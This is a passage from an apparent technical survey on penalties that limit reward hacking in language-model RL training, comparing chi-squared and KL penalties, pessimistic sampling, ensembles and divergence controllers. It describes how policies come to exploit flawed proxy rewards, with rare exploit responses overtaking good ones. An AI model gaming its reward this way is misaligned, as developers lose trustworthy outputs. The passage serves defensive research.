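The methods above need true scores for calibration. A different penalty can guarantee some improvement from a single fact about the proxy, its correlation with the true reward under the base model. This penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Eπ[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1.

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. If an exploit's probability rises from 0.1% to 10%, it contributes 0.46 nats to KL but 10 to χ².

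To see why the correlation is enough, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model, and call their correlation ρ.

1. Split the true reward into ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder e, which is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base model.
2. The average of e under the new model equals the base-model covariance of e with the ratio π/π0. The variance of this ratio is χ², so the average of e can't be below −√χ².
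3. The part of the ratio that rises linearly with the proxy has no covariance with e. Removing it improves the limit to −√(χ² − G²), where G is the gain in proxy reward.

Therefore

true gain ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives this bound and trains the policy to maximize it. The paper extends *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which subtracts √(1 − ρ²)√χ² from the proxy gain. Both penalties get weaker as the correlation ρ rises.

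The type of penalty can matter a lot. In the earlier exploit example, where the correlation was 0.95, the best KL penalty reaches an average true reward of 0.49. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty reaches 0.91, with 96% good responses and 4% exploits, and the robust version reaches 0.96, with 2% exploits. Under a chi-squared penalty, a response's probability grows roughly linearly with its proxy score above some threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially, so the rare exploits soon overtake the good responses.

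This protection is hard to extend to large changes in long texts. A divergence of K nats implies a χ² of at least e^K − 1, which is about 147 at 5 nats. At that level, even with a correlation of 0.95, neither method guarantees an improvement unless the proxy rises by more than 3.8 standard deviations. A Gaussian proxy can rise by at most 3.2 at 5 nats, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the true reward will improve, although it may.

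For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues base the penalty on how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there, because a small change in behavior can lead to very different situations. They train a second network to estimate the ratio of these frequencies. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF, they found that this penalty prevented overoptimization better than the usual KL penalty and was less sensitive to its coefficient.

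Developers usually don't know the correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled way to choose it, so they tried several values and selected 0.9 for glucose control and 0.4 for RLHF based on worst-case scores. Their policies had better worst-case scores than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. The advantage in worst-case scores is partly due to training the policies on that measure.

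### Pessimism when choosing a response

Chi-squared penalties can also work without training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) draw candidates from the base model and use rejection sampling to select one according to the distribution that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. They call this pessimism because it discounts high scores on rare responses. Beyond a number of draws set by the penalty, drawing more doesn't raise the proxy reward, so it can't cause further overoptimization.

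Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on base responses, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy that the developer hopes to match. If C is at least 16, every method has a shortfall of at least ε√C/4 for some rewards. With ε = 0.04 and C = 100, that is 0.1 points. More draws can't remove this loss, which can be reduced only by a better proxy or a base model that writes good responses more often.

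On grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy leveled off. The best penalty strength depends on the proxy's error and on how often the base model writes good responses, and developers seldom know either.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several trained reward models. A more cautious version uses the lowest score, or subtracts a multiple of the models' disagreement from the average. Ensembles need no true scores, but they help only where the models make different mistakes.

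Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino work out the limit for equally accurate models whose scores are Gaussian and have the same correlation η with one another. An ensemble of m such models is worth

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, ten models are worth about three, and no number is worth more than four. If labelers reward copied text, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected theirs did, every model trained on their choices may learn to reward it. The models would then agree, and even the cautious version would see no reason to lower the score. In their RLHF test, Liu, Sun and Zheng found that an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the base model.

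### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusted λ according to the current gap between K and its target. *Pixelis* (2026), a work on visual reasoning, uses a controller that also responds to the gap accumulated over past steps and to how quickly the gap is changing. The target is 0.15 nats per token, and λ can range from 0.001 to 100. If the divergence jumps from 0.15 to 0.25 nats per token, the controller raises λ by about 4% in the next step.

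With a controller, the developer doesn't have to guess which λ will produce a given K, but still has to choose the target, for example with Aouad and colleagues' log(pM). The controller also can't distinguish useful changes from drift, so drift can account for much of the allowed K.

Under a fixed per-token target, a response's total divergence grows with its length. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. At 0.15 nats per token, a 200-token response diverges by 30 nats and a 2,000-token response by 300. The paper's method replaces the fixed base model with a moving average of recent versions of the policy. Its approximate analysis shows that the policy diverges further from a slower-moving average unless λ rises or the learning rate falls.

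Other methods limit each update instead. *LoGRA* (2026) compares several limits over long training runs, with two seeds for each. Between steps 700 and 800, average accuracy was 70.3% without KL control, 71.0% with a KL budget of 0.00015 per update, and 63.4% with a budget ten times as large. With only two seeds, the 0.7-point gain is weak evidence that the small budget helps, but the large budget did much worse, scoring 6.9 points below training without KL control.

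A limit on each update only very loosely constrains the total distance from the base model. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved. If each update had a KL of 0.00015, 800 updates in unrelated directions would add up to a KL of about 0.12, while 800 in the same direction would reach 96.

### What reported settings can show

Published settings are hard to compare because they refer to different quantities.

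| Work | Reported setting | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | K of 6 or 10 nats | Whole response |
| DeepSeekMath | λ = 0.04 | Rewards divided by each group's standard deviation |
| Liu and colleagues | λ = 0.1 | Scores from a learned reward model |
| *Pixelis* | K of 0.15 nats | Average per token |
| *LoGRA* | KL budget of 0.00015 | Each update |

Developers sometimes don't know the scale of the reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the changes that reinforcement learning made to one model as a reward for training another. The size of this reward depends on the first model's original reward and penalty, and neither can be recovered from its weights. The paper therefore concludes that no single coefficient can be calibrated in advance for every pair of models, and it adjusts the coefficient during training.

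Even when the scale is clear, λ may not determine where training stops. If DeepSeekMath's rescaled rewards were Gaussian, the optimum at λ = 0.04 would be about 310 nats from the reference model. At 20 nats, an optimal policy would still gain about 0.16 standard deviations of reward for each additional nat, four times the penalty. A run that ended there would have stopped because of its length, learning rate or clipping, and a somewhat different λ might have made little difference.

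Pass/fail rewards help explain why recipes such as those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 can omit the penalty. At λ = 0.04, the optimal model's odds of a correct response are e^25, or about 70 billion, times the base model's. Unless the base model's correct responses are extremely rare, the optimal model should almost always be right, much as it would be with no penalty. A larger λ can prevent learning on problems that the base model rarely solves, as it may have done on d'Aliberti and colleagues' algebra task.

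Comparisons of runs with and without a penalty, like those by Ackermann and colleagues, are better evidence than a training recipe, which usually describes one successful run and leaves out the failed attempts. If a recipe's developers measured only correct answers, their results don't show how much variety or earlier ability the model lost without a penalty.
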